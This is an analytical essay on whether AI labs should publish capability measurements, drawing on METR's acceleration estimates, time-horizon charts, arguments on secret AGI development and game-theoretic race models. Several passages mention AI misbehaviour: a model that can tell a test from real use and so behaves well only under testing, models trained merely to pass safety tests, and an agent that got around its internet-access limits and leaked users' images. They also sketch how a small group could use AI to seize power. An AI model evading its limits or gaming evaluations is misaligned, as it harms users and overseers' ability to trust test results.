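If the outside inputs double before the later period begins, c is 0.5, the same as Christiano's guess. If they don't grow, c is zero, no matter how much AI speeds up its own development. With this feedback alone, a one-day lead stays one day, because the same chain of events happens a day earlier. But the feedback also brings the later period closer, which gives the outside inputs less time to grow. If they double every two years, c is 0.5 when the later period is two years away but only 0.16 when it is six months away. At 0.16, a later day has to be worth more than six present days to make up for losing one present day.

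This model leaves out neglected inputs, which would raise c. It also assumes that the publication doesn't change k(t). If the publication persuades investors to build more chip factories, c can fall below zero.

Christiano argued in a footnote that having AI do much of the research has two effects that cancel out. Later time becomes more valuable because more work gets done each day (v rises), and it becomes equally harder to win back (c falls). These effects cancel only if AI speeds up preparation as much as it speeds up AI development. It might do so for some safety research, but it won't for elections or treaty negotiations, so v probably rises by less than c falls.

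### How much AI is speeding up research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true multiple near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

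The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

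Anthropic's public estimate in August had been lower, with the company reporting that AI had sped up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two. An unpublished version of that report gave a central estimate of just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under a standard economic model, if they had spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, their output would be 8^0.5, or 2.83, times its former level. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, because some of the extra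 code is probably wordy or barely useful. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, even a 2.83-fold increase in output would make research and development as a whole only about 1.77 times as fast.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled overall progress. More computing power also drives progress, so algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Experiments need computing power too, and if it matters as much as labour, the labour speed-up must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra arrived at roughly ten times. The easy ideas do run out, as Christiano's argument requires, but Anthropic may have been adding AI labour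 quickly enough to avoid a slowdown.

Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits Cotra's figure, but self-reports are poor evidence. In an early-2025 trial that Kwa cites, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

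| Source | What the figure covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models only | Overall progress, all causes | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | Overall progress, all causes | 1.4 |
| Kwa | Researchers, from help with coding | About 2.5 |
| Cotra | Researchers, if overall progress has doubled | About 10 |

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, substantially revised its views based on METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July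 2027 and mid-2028.

The same data can be read less dramatically. In a November 2026 entry in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that OpenAI's rate of progress had roughly doubled once in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's rate also doubled once, about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic was late to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning. If so, the doubling came mostly from catching up on a neglected input and less from AI research assistance. METR's 1.4 figure for all developers fits this explanation fairly well, but the redacted evidence might rule it out.

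Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects much slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These are forecasts, and someone could accept METR's estimate of the current speed-up and still expect other obstacles to slow AI down.

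### If the valuable period has already begun

Christiano's calculation compared a day in 2023 with a day when AI was very powerful. A lab deciding whether to publish in December 2026 has to start the comparison from that date instead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July, though METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. If so, researchers already have something close to the realistic systems that were supposed to make later days valuable, and losing a day now means losing one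 of those valuable days.

Suppose a day in 2026 is worth two days in 2023, and a day in the last stretch before transformative AI is worth three. Then v is 1.5. With six months to go and outside inputs doubling every two years, c is about 0.16. The net effect of a one-day acceleration is 0.16 × 1.5 − 1, or −0.76 present days, which is a loss of about 1.5 days at their 2023 value. Christiano's central guesses put the loss from a one-day acceleration in 2023 at zero.

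The last stretch could be worth much more than three. If each of its days were worth twenty days in 2023, v would be 10 and the same acceleration would produce a net gain of 0.6 present days. This would require people to make extraordinarily good use of a few extra hours near the end, and developers to give them the chance.

Someone who shares Erdil's view has better reason to rely on clawback. If outside inputs doubled every two years until 2040, c would be about 0.99, and later days would need to be only slightly more valuable than present ones. Fourteen years of such growth is doubtful, but even three doublings would give c = 0.88. People who expect transformative AI within a year or two can't count on getting much time back, so they need larger benefits of other kinds to justify publishing.

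## What outsiders learn from published capabilities

The largest benefit Christiano claimed for publishing test results was a better understanding of what AI can do. He thought this understanding would reduce the risk from powerful AI by much more than it sped AI up. Test results reduce risk only if somebody reads them and acts differently, so his claim depends on who reads them and what they learn.

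### How understanding could reduce risk

Christiano expected developers to take precautions in proportion to what they think their models can do. A lab deciding how well to protect a model from theft, for example, has to consider what a thief could do with it. Ordinary company security looks good enough if the staff think the model is a mediocre programmer, but they will probably want much more if they know it can break into corporate networks unaided.

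He also expected governments to react to dangerous capabilities. A major "warning shot", such as an AI system taking over a data centre, would get their attention without any test results. If nothing like that happened, he thought information about capabilities would be extremely important for policy, more so than for investment or researchers' interest.

A developer who underestimates a model can follow every step of a careful safety plan and still release a dangerous system. For example, the developer may rely on how the model behaves in tests, assuming it can't tell a test from real use. If it can, good behaviour in the tests is weak evidence that it will behave well after release.

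Better information also makes reckless positions harder to defend. A company that wants to skip a precaution can claim that its model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, which is a respectable reason as long as nobody knows whether it's true.

Christiano expected these effects to be especially large in the few years after 2023, when most of the risk came from the possibility that AI would take humanity by surprise. He thought dangerous capabilities would become increasingly clear later anyway. So even a lab that accepts his reasoning can't simply reuse his 2023 estimate in December 2026.

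Open Philanthropy reasoned along similar lines when it offered to fund new tests of language model agents in late 2023. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others thought that narrow tests and hype had massively overstated what the models could do. Existing tests couldn't settle this disagreement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, sceptical and worried experts had made the same predictions about scores on standard tests, so higher scores alone were unlikely to bring their views closer.

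Open Philanthropy therefore wanted tasks from real professions, at least some of them important enough that both camps would take success seriously. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, for example, suggested telling an AI system to make a million dollars. The programme gave out $25 million and rejected proposals that mainly offered better agent designs, so most of the money did not go to the work most likely to speed up AI.

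### Why Christiano expected little acceleration

Christiano accepted that information about capabilities speeds up AI development somewhat. Investors who have underestimated AI may spend more, and researchers who know where models fail may make faster progress. He thought the effect was small, for several reasons besides clawback.

A legislator may learn a lot from a published score, but people who work with language models every day learn little from it because they already have a good sense of what the models can do. Publication therefore has the least influence on this second group, which does the most to speed AI up.

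Extra enthusiasm also has diminishing returns. In 2023 many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could, and shortages of computing power, money and trained scientists were starting to hold them back. Another enthusiastic executive could do little to relieve those shortages. Christiano thought clear evidence had a stronger effect on the policies of governments and labs.

Many other things also set the pace of AI progress, including hardware, commercial demand, the quality of research ideas and the time it takes to train engineers. Most of them can't have a giant effect. If people attribute 40% of the pace to hype, 50% to chips, 40% to new ideas and 30% to talent, they have explained 160% of it. Christiano often felt that the most alarmed critics of acceleration, taken together, were making this mistake.

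He also thought recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and general gains in efficiency. Neither requires detailed knowledge of what models do well or badly, so most of the acceleration would come from extra money and little from better research.

This argument is weakest for investors. They may know as little about AI as legislators do, so they can learn just as much from a clear chart. Shortages limit what new investment can achieve at first, but some of it pays for more chip factories.

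Christiano guesses that sharing does five to ten times as much good as harm, and that better understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and better understanding cuts it by a fifth, to 16%. That benefit of 4 percentage points implies a harm of 0.4 to 0.8 points. If each lost month adds 0.1 points of risk, as in the earlier worked example, that harm is equivalent to four to eight months of acceleration.

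This is a lot of acceleration, although it would come from a broad improvement in understanding and not from one paper. The ratio is favourable mainly because the assumed benefit is large. Someone who doubts that people would act on what they learned can reject the ratio without disputing Christiano's claims about speed.

### False security and the missing plan

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, had this doubt. In reply to a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey about funding such measurements, he wrote that he would feel better about the project if he expected it to help more. He thought there was a good chance that the tests would give a false sense of security and fail to measure the real issues. Even if they did measure them, he saw no workable plan for responding if the tests found dangerous capabilities.

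A simple formula shows how these objections fit together. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it with probability s. If the test detects it, people take precautions worth G. If the test misses it, people relax, and their false confidence does harm L. Publishing the result helps on balance if

s × G > (1 − s) × L

If a warning does as much good as false confidence does harm, the test has to catch more than half of the dangerous cases to do more good than harm. If false confidence does three times as much harm as a warning does good, the test has to catch more than three quarters. Soares's first objection is that the test may catch only a small share of dangerous cases. His second is that a warning does almost no good because nobody knows what to do with it, and in that case even a very good test achieves nothing.

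Soares considered some visibility into capabilities more or less necessary, and could imagine tests helping people set hard limits on AI and check that developers respected them. But he didn't expect people to use tests that way. He predicted that developers would either train their models against the tools meant to reveal danger, or realise they were in deep trouble and slow down a lot. He would have preferred people to work on the limits straight away, along with other approaches to AI.

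### What published measurements changed

METR's time horizon is a good test of these arguments, because so many people follow it. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task by how long it takes people. The usual method fits a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and β determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H.

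*Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of an Odd Lots podcast episode, reports that METR's time horizon for 80% success lags the one for 50% by roughly two doublings. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon would have been about 3 hours.

The measurements clearly changed forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12, though the measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. Even if horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months, 12 hours in February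 would have become about 32 by December. Cotra works at METR, so this was an informed insider revising a forecast.

Measurements can also calm people down. Greenblatt had considered a very fast scenario for 2025 in which AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's figures showed that it hadn't, which counted against the scenario.

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before had a larger effect. It led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply, and AP (2026) reported it to the general public the day METR released it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, was surprised that so many people were surprised, and pointed out that people inside the labs had been saying the same thing publicly for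 some time. This fits Christiano's view that insiders already know, and suggests that outsiders discount what insiders tell them until someone independent confirms it.

The evidence that publication affects company decisions is weaker. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not intended. Christiano thought warning shots of this kind could serve the same purpose as test results. The apparent acceleration of AI added to the alarm, and researchers and company leaders began to call for slower development. Brinsa notes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern. METR published its estimate more than a month later,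 so Amodei can't have learned about that role from the publication.

Companies have at least tied some decisions to measurements in advance. Anthropic has capability thresholds for automated research, and Cotra read METR's report as evidence that the company had crossed the one for "dramatic acceleration". A threshold commits a company to act when a measurement reaches a set level, which Soares found missing in 2023, but it helps only if the company keeps that commitment.

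The link between published capabilities and legislation is the hardest to find. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large survey of the science of AI risk. That puts the chart in front of officials, but it doesn't show that the chart led to a binding rule. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge was voluntary, and the incidents may have had more to do with it than any chart. After METR's November report, Mowshowitz was still urging Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the evidence behind it.

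According to the podcast summary, investors widely use the time-horizon chart as a reason to bet on AI, while its creators stress its limits. Christiano conceded this side effect. The chart may have brought in new money, or people who were going to invest anyway may have used it to support their decision. Nobody can tell which from the chart's popularity.

**Development targets.** Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can mark, and these are also the easiest to put in a test. A developer who wants a better score can therefore often train on similar tasks, and the score may then exaggerate what the model can do. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell when it included other developers' models, and Bot Mutiny reports one possible reason, which is that rivals train this way more than Anthropic does. Cotra raises a more serious worry about alignment tests, which check whether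 models behave as intended. Outsiders can't easily tell if training has merely taught a model to pass, so a good score can hide a danger.

The record is therefore mixed for both Christiano and Soares. Published results changed what informed people expected within weeks, but incidents seem to have done more to change what companies did. Soares was right that good news can rest on weak tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR could identify the problem because it could see the reasoning and the survey results. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion, readers would have been just as reassured but less likely to find out that the evidence was weak.

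Many people in the field now support slowing down, one of the two reactions Soares predicted, but they don't yet have good ways to do it. Cotra argues that companies and outside evaluators are talking about "verifying" safety before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. G in the formula is no longer zero, but its size depends on methods that researchers still have to develop. Cotra wants the evidence public partly so that they can develop them.

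### When readers take away the wrong thing

A correct result can mislead people who apply it too broadly. In August 2025, METR described how it had dealt with this problem for two studies that seemed to conflict. One was the time-horizon paper, whose claims METR had meant to cover only software tasks that a computer can score. Many readers took them to cover tasks of every kind. The paper discussed this limit at length, but in retrospect METR wished it had been clearer in shorter pieces such as the blog post.

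The other was the early-2025 trial in which experienced software developers worked more slowly with AI tools while believing the tools had sped them up. METR worried that people would conclude AI was useless. It considered basing the main chart's title on the finding that developers overestimate the help they get, which had stronger statistical support and probably applied more widely. It put the slowdown in the title instead. The effect was real and in some tension with METR's earlier results, so playing it down could have made the evidence look more consistent than it was. METR expected many people to see only the chart, so it put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle.

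METR's policy is to describe its results as accurately as it can at every length, from a sentence to a full paper. Hurried readers would have made predictable mistakes if METR had published its data without interpretation. Reporting only the lesson METR thought correct would have passed on its own errors if its general view of AI was wrong. If METR hadn't written a summary, other people who knew less about the study would have written one.

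Outsiders misread time horizons partly because a tenfold increase can be much harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line on METR's chart can therefore hide changes in how hard the progress was.

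The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that timing people in different reasonable ways could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For instance, top engineers at AI labs would be faster than the skilled professionals METR used. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people as very small and biased, and the tasks as contrived. It also argues more broadly that a flawed chart can persuade experts when it appears to rigorously support what they already believe.

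These results may carry over poorly to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses estimates derived from a broader index of benchmark scores, so part of the gap may come from that conversion, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

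METR's own later work supports this conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Their update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

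Misreading can make a publication both more harmful and less useful. An investor who thinks a 12-hour horizon means AI can do any job lasting 12 hours may invest too much. A legislator who makes the same mistake may prepare for the wrong problems, or stop listening when the predicted changes don't arrive. But when people already overestimate AI, publishing accurate results could slow its development. The figures Naam used came from the companies themselves, and an investor who took them seriously would have less reason to hurry.

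Careful wording matters for reassuring results as well. Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up of its research was less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private figures, calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader could easily have taken "less than two" to mean well below two.

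### The case against developing powerful AI in secret

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo considered a more extreme form of secrecy than withholding a measurement, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard about a new capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected companies to lengthen this delay as they approached AGI, because they would fear public anger, faster competitors and a government shutdown.

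In that situation, a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the most advanced AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was AI that was far more capable than people and had the wrong goals, while those in charge believed it was safe. Outside researchers could catch mistakes the insiders missed, but they wouldn't know there was anything to check.

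Secrecy would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted. A tiny group would control it and could use it to take over the government or, less dramatically, to avoid being held to account for earlier recklessness. Kokotajlo once hoped to prevent this by making sure that good people reached AGI first, but he came to think that even good people would find the power tempting.

He had also believed that openness would make the race between developers worse. By 2025 he thought rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless, and that even if the American public didn't know what was happening, China would find out by spying. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

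Kokotajlo asked company leaders to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and proposed voluntary or government-required disclosures that would make the promise hard to break. None of these disclosures involves publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Proposed disclosure | What outsiders gain | What rivals might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Best internal scores on all important capabilities, once models pass certain benchmarks | Warning months before a product launch | Which abilities are within reach and worth funding |
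| Monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers to models in internal use | A chance to look for dangerous behaviour and do safety research | What the models are good at, and answers to train their own models on |
| A public "safety case" explaining why the company thinks it is not endangering people | Reasoning they can criticise | Mostly little, unless it describes how the company trains its models |
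| Freedom for employees to comment on the safety case without clearing it first | News of disagreements inside the company | Occasional hints about methods |

Kokotajlo estimated that this would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety work. The same small group would still make the decisions, but they would hear from more people first and would find it harder to seize power unnoticed. He wasn't confident in the argument, and was even less confident in the particular proposals.

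A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that publicity wouldn't spread power, because whoever decides the AI's goals holds the power. The reader argued that if the developers told the world, the president could take over that decision, and that if they tried to let everyone decide, they would have no reliable way to combine so many people's preferences. This is a good reason to doubt that disclosure would produce a democratic outcome. It weakens the safety argument less, because outside researchers can find a flaw in a model no matter who controls it.

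In another reply, a commenter expected the proposed disclosures to speed up other developers by leaking a great deal of useful information. Developers could use the scores to find the right research and to raise very large investments. With access to the models, they could also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Kokotajlo answered that people exaggerate this risk, because the main foreign rivals would already know most of what was disclosed. That answer is more convincing for a well-funded intelligence service than for a smaller American company or an open-source project, which can't spy on the leading lab to the same extent.

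Another participant thought that investors and people in the industry basically knew what was happening already, but that the broader public was harder to rouse because, without credible sources, people could dismiss the warnings as hype. If that's right, disclosure improves public understanding a lot and speeds up AI only a little, as Christiano argued for ordinary test results. The first commenter suggested that the main disagreement might be over how big the speed-up would be.

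A rough estimate shows how much turns on it. Let T be the number of months by which a disclosure brings forward what rivals learn, k the share they would have known anyway, and s the extra speed they would get from knowing all of it. Then

months gained by rivals ≈ T × (1 − k) × s

If T is six months, the middle of Kokotajlo's range, rivals who already know 80% and would be 10% faster with full knowledge gain 0.12 months, or about four days. Rivals who know only 20% and would be 40% faster with full knowledge gain almost two months. These inputs are invented, but neither set is absurd, and the results differ by a factor of 16. The break-even point for publishing in the earlier worked example was one lost month, which lies between them. Someone who thinks secrecy makes catastrophe likely, as Kokotajlo does, would accept losing more than a month.

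Publishing a result brings transformative AI forward by no more than the time rivals gain from it, unless the leading company speeds up in response. If a rival six months behind the leader gains two months, the leader still gets there first, on the same date as it would have without the publication.

Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report because the evidence could help other developers, so it evidently thinks parts of the leak would be large. Companies have commercial reasons to say this, so the redactions are weak evidence about the size of the effect, but they show where Anthropic expects it to come from. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, while in October Anthropic gave computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Kokotajlo doesn't ask for information about either. Access to the models themselves is probably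 the item on his list that could leak the most, because a rival could learn from their answers without finding out how Anthropic trained them.

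## What rivals learn: races and agreed limits

If a rival learns something from a leading lab's publication, it may work faster, and both companies may do less safety work, either because the gap between them has narrowed or because they now know how narrow it is. Bostrom ranked this effect on competition above the lost time.

### What a lead is good for

A lab that is well ahead can use some of its lead to improve safety. It can stop to fix a flaw, or build a safer system that performs less well, such as one that asks a person before taking any risky step. In the abstract of the paper's journal version, Bostrom warned that openness about science, source code and possibly capabilities could leave the winner of the race no room for safety methods that cause delay or limit performance.

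Suppose the leader is six months ahead. It wants to stop for three months to fix a flaw, and to use a safer design that sets performance back by about two months. It can do both and still finish first. But suppose it has published the training method behind its success, and the nearest rival is only two months behind. The safer design alone would use up the lead, and the pause would put the rival ahead.

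Even without greed, a conscientious lab may cut a pause short because it believes its rival would be more careless with the same technology, while the rival believes the same about the lab.

Events in 2026 count against the strictest version of this worry. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI's pause followed several safety incidents. In one, an AI agent got around the limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot service, which leaked users' images. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).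 So companies with close rivals can stop for some weeks, but these pauses don't show whether one of them would stop for six months with a rival two months behind.

A lead can also improve how other companies behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and competitors copy the practice to keep up. Amodei thinks the leading company can exert the most pressure this way, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A lab that gave away its lead would also lose some of this influence.

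On the other hand, a close race makes it harder for anyone to seize control. Bostrom expected openness to lower the chance that a small group would keep the benefits of AI for itself. A group two years ahead might use its AI to disable competitors or take over a government before anyone could respond, but with a lead of only two months it would face others with nearly the same abilities. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) thought people were justified in fearing that a few would get to create AGI and choose its values.

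Publishing AI methods may spread power less than it appears to. Once everybody has the same methods, whoever has the most computing power has the advantage, and only a few companies and countries have enough to compete.

The weight given to the fear of capture should depend on how bad capture would be. If publishing a method raised the chance of a catastrophic accident by one percentage point and lowered the chance of capture by two, those two effects would favour publishing only if capture were more than half as bad as the accident. Kokotajlo would probably say capture is that bad, since he fears secret development largely because of what a tiny group could do with AGI. Someone who expected the winners to share generously would disagree.

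### What happens when labs know where they stand

When a lab publishes a training method, rivals can use it, so the gap between them narrows. A progress chart doesn't change the gap, but rivals can see from it how wide the gap is. That may still be dangerous if labs take more risks once they know their position.

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

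A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. μ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, the largest possible difference in ability helps a team twice as much as dropping every precaution.

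They then worked out the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. Each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, and chooses s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)).
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

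If a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions and s is 1.

When information is public, the second team can overtake the leader only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team only if es is greater than Δ. The leader can raise its safety level as far as Δ/e, but above that the second team will lower its own safety enough to overtake.

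With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of ability (μ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, the teams take full precautions when they know nothing, and each step towards more knowledge adds risk, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found surprising. A team that doesn't know the size of its lead chooses its precautions by averaging over the possibilities. Once teams know, one with a small lead drops most of its precautions, and one with a big lead can't make up for this because it can't be more than fully safe.

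But in the bottom row, where each team values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, public information is safer than private information. A leader who sees that no rival is close can take fewer risks, and needs only half as large a lead to be fully safe.

Real labs know roughly how good their own models are, so the "no information" column doesn't apply to them. A lab that publishes its position moves the race from private towards public information. In this model, that raises the risk in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and lowers it in the bottom row. A lab that publishes can't limit the information to the rivals it is friendly with.

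Labs also know a good deal about one another already, because they can test each other's released products. But they can't test a model that a competitor is still training, or has finished but not released.

### How decisive the race is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager dropped this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, too, competitors give up safety for performance, but a race can be more or less decisive. A small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory in a highly decisive race but only improves the odds in a less decisive one.

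A standard formula from the economics of contests illustrates the difference. If two competitors have performance a and b, the chance that the one with performance a wins is

p = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

where r is the decisiveness. For a competitor that performs 10% better than its opponent, p is about 52% when r is 1, 62% when r is 5 and 99% when r is 50. Dropping a precaution to gain that 10% is hardly worth the danger in the first case. In the last it can decide everything.

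Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that private information makes races more dangerous across much of the range of decisiveness, meaning how much a slight edge is worth. Public information does so only when a race is highly decisive. If they are right, publishing one's position should be harmless or helpful in most races and harmful in highly decisive ones.

A small lead over other AI companies doesn't look very decisive at present. Several companies sell similar products, and one that falls behind for a few months keeps most of its customers. That could change in the last stretch before transformative AI. If AI does most of the research by then, a company slightly ahead might pull away, and everyone would know this. Publishing the same chart might therefore reduce risk in 2026 and increase it a year or two later.

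In both models, competitors observe one another and react, but they can't make agreements. An AI lab might publish its position to help rivals reach an agreement, since it is hard to agree on a limit when nobody knows how close anyone is to it. OpenAI gave this as its reason for publishing its loss record.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's record is a good test case because it shows where the company stands but almost nothing about its methods. According to The Rupture Brief, the company had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify informing competitors. He wanted the measure to become a common way of comparing developers, and offered OpenAI's figures as a first step.

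The table below gives Pachocki's main figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexity each implies. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
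| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences matter because a model makes this prediction at every step, and small improvements in prediction have gone along with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear at a loss of 0.70. According to thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Anyone who sets a limit at a particular loss is therefore guessing what it will prevent.

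METR found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026, which affects how soon such a limit would matter. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and reach 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take roughly three years. If the recent rate continues, companies have months to agree on a limit, and laws and treaties usually take longer.

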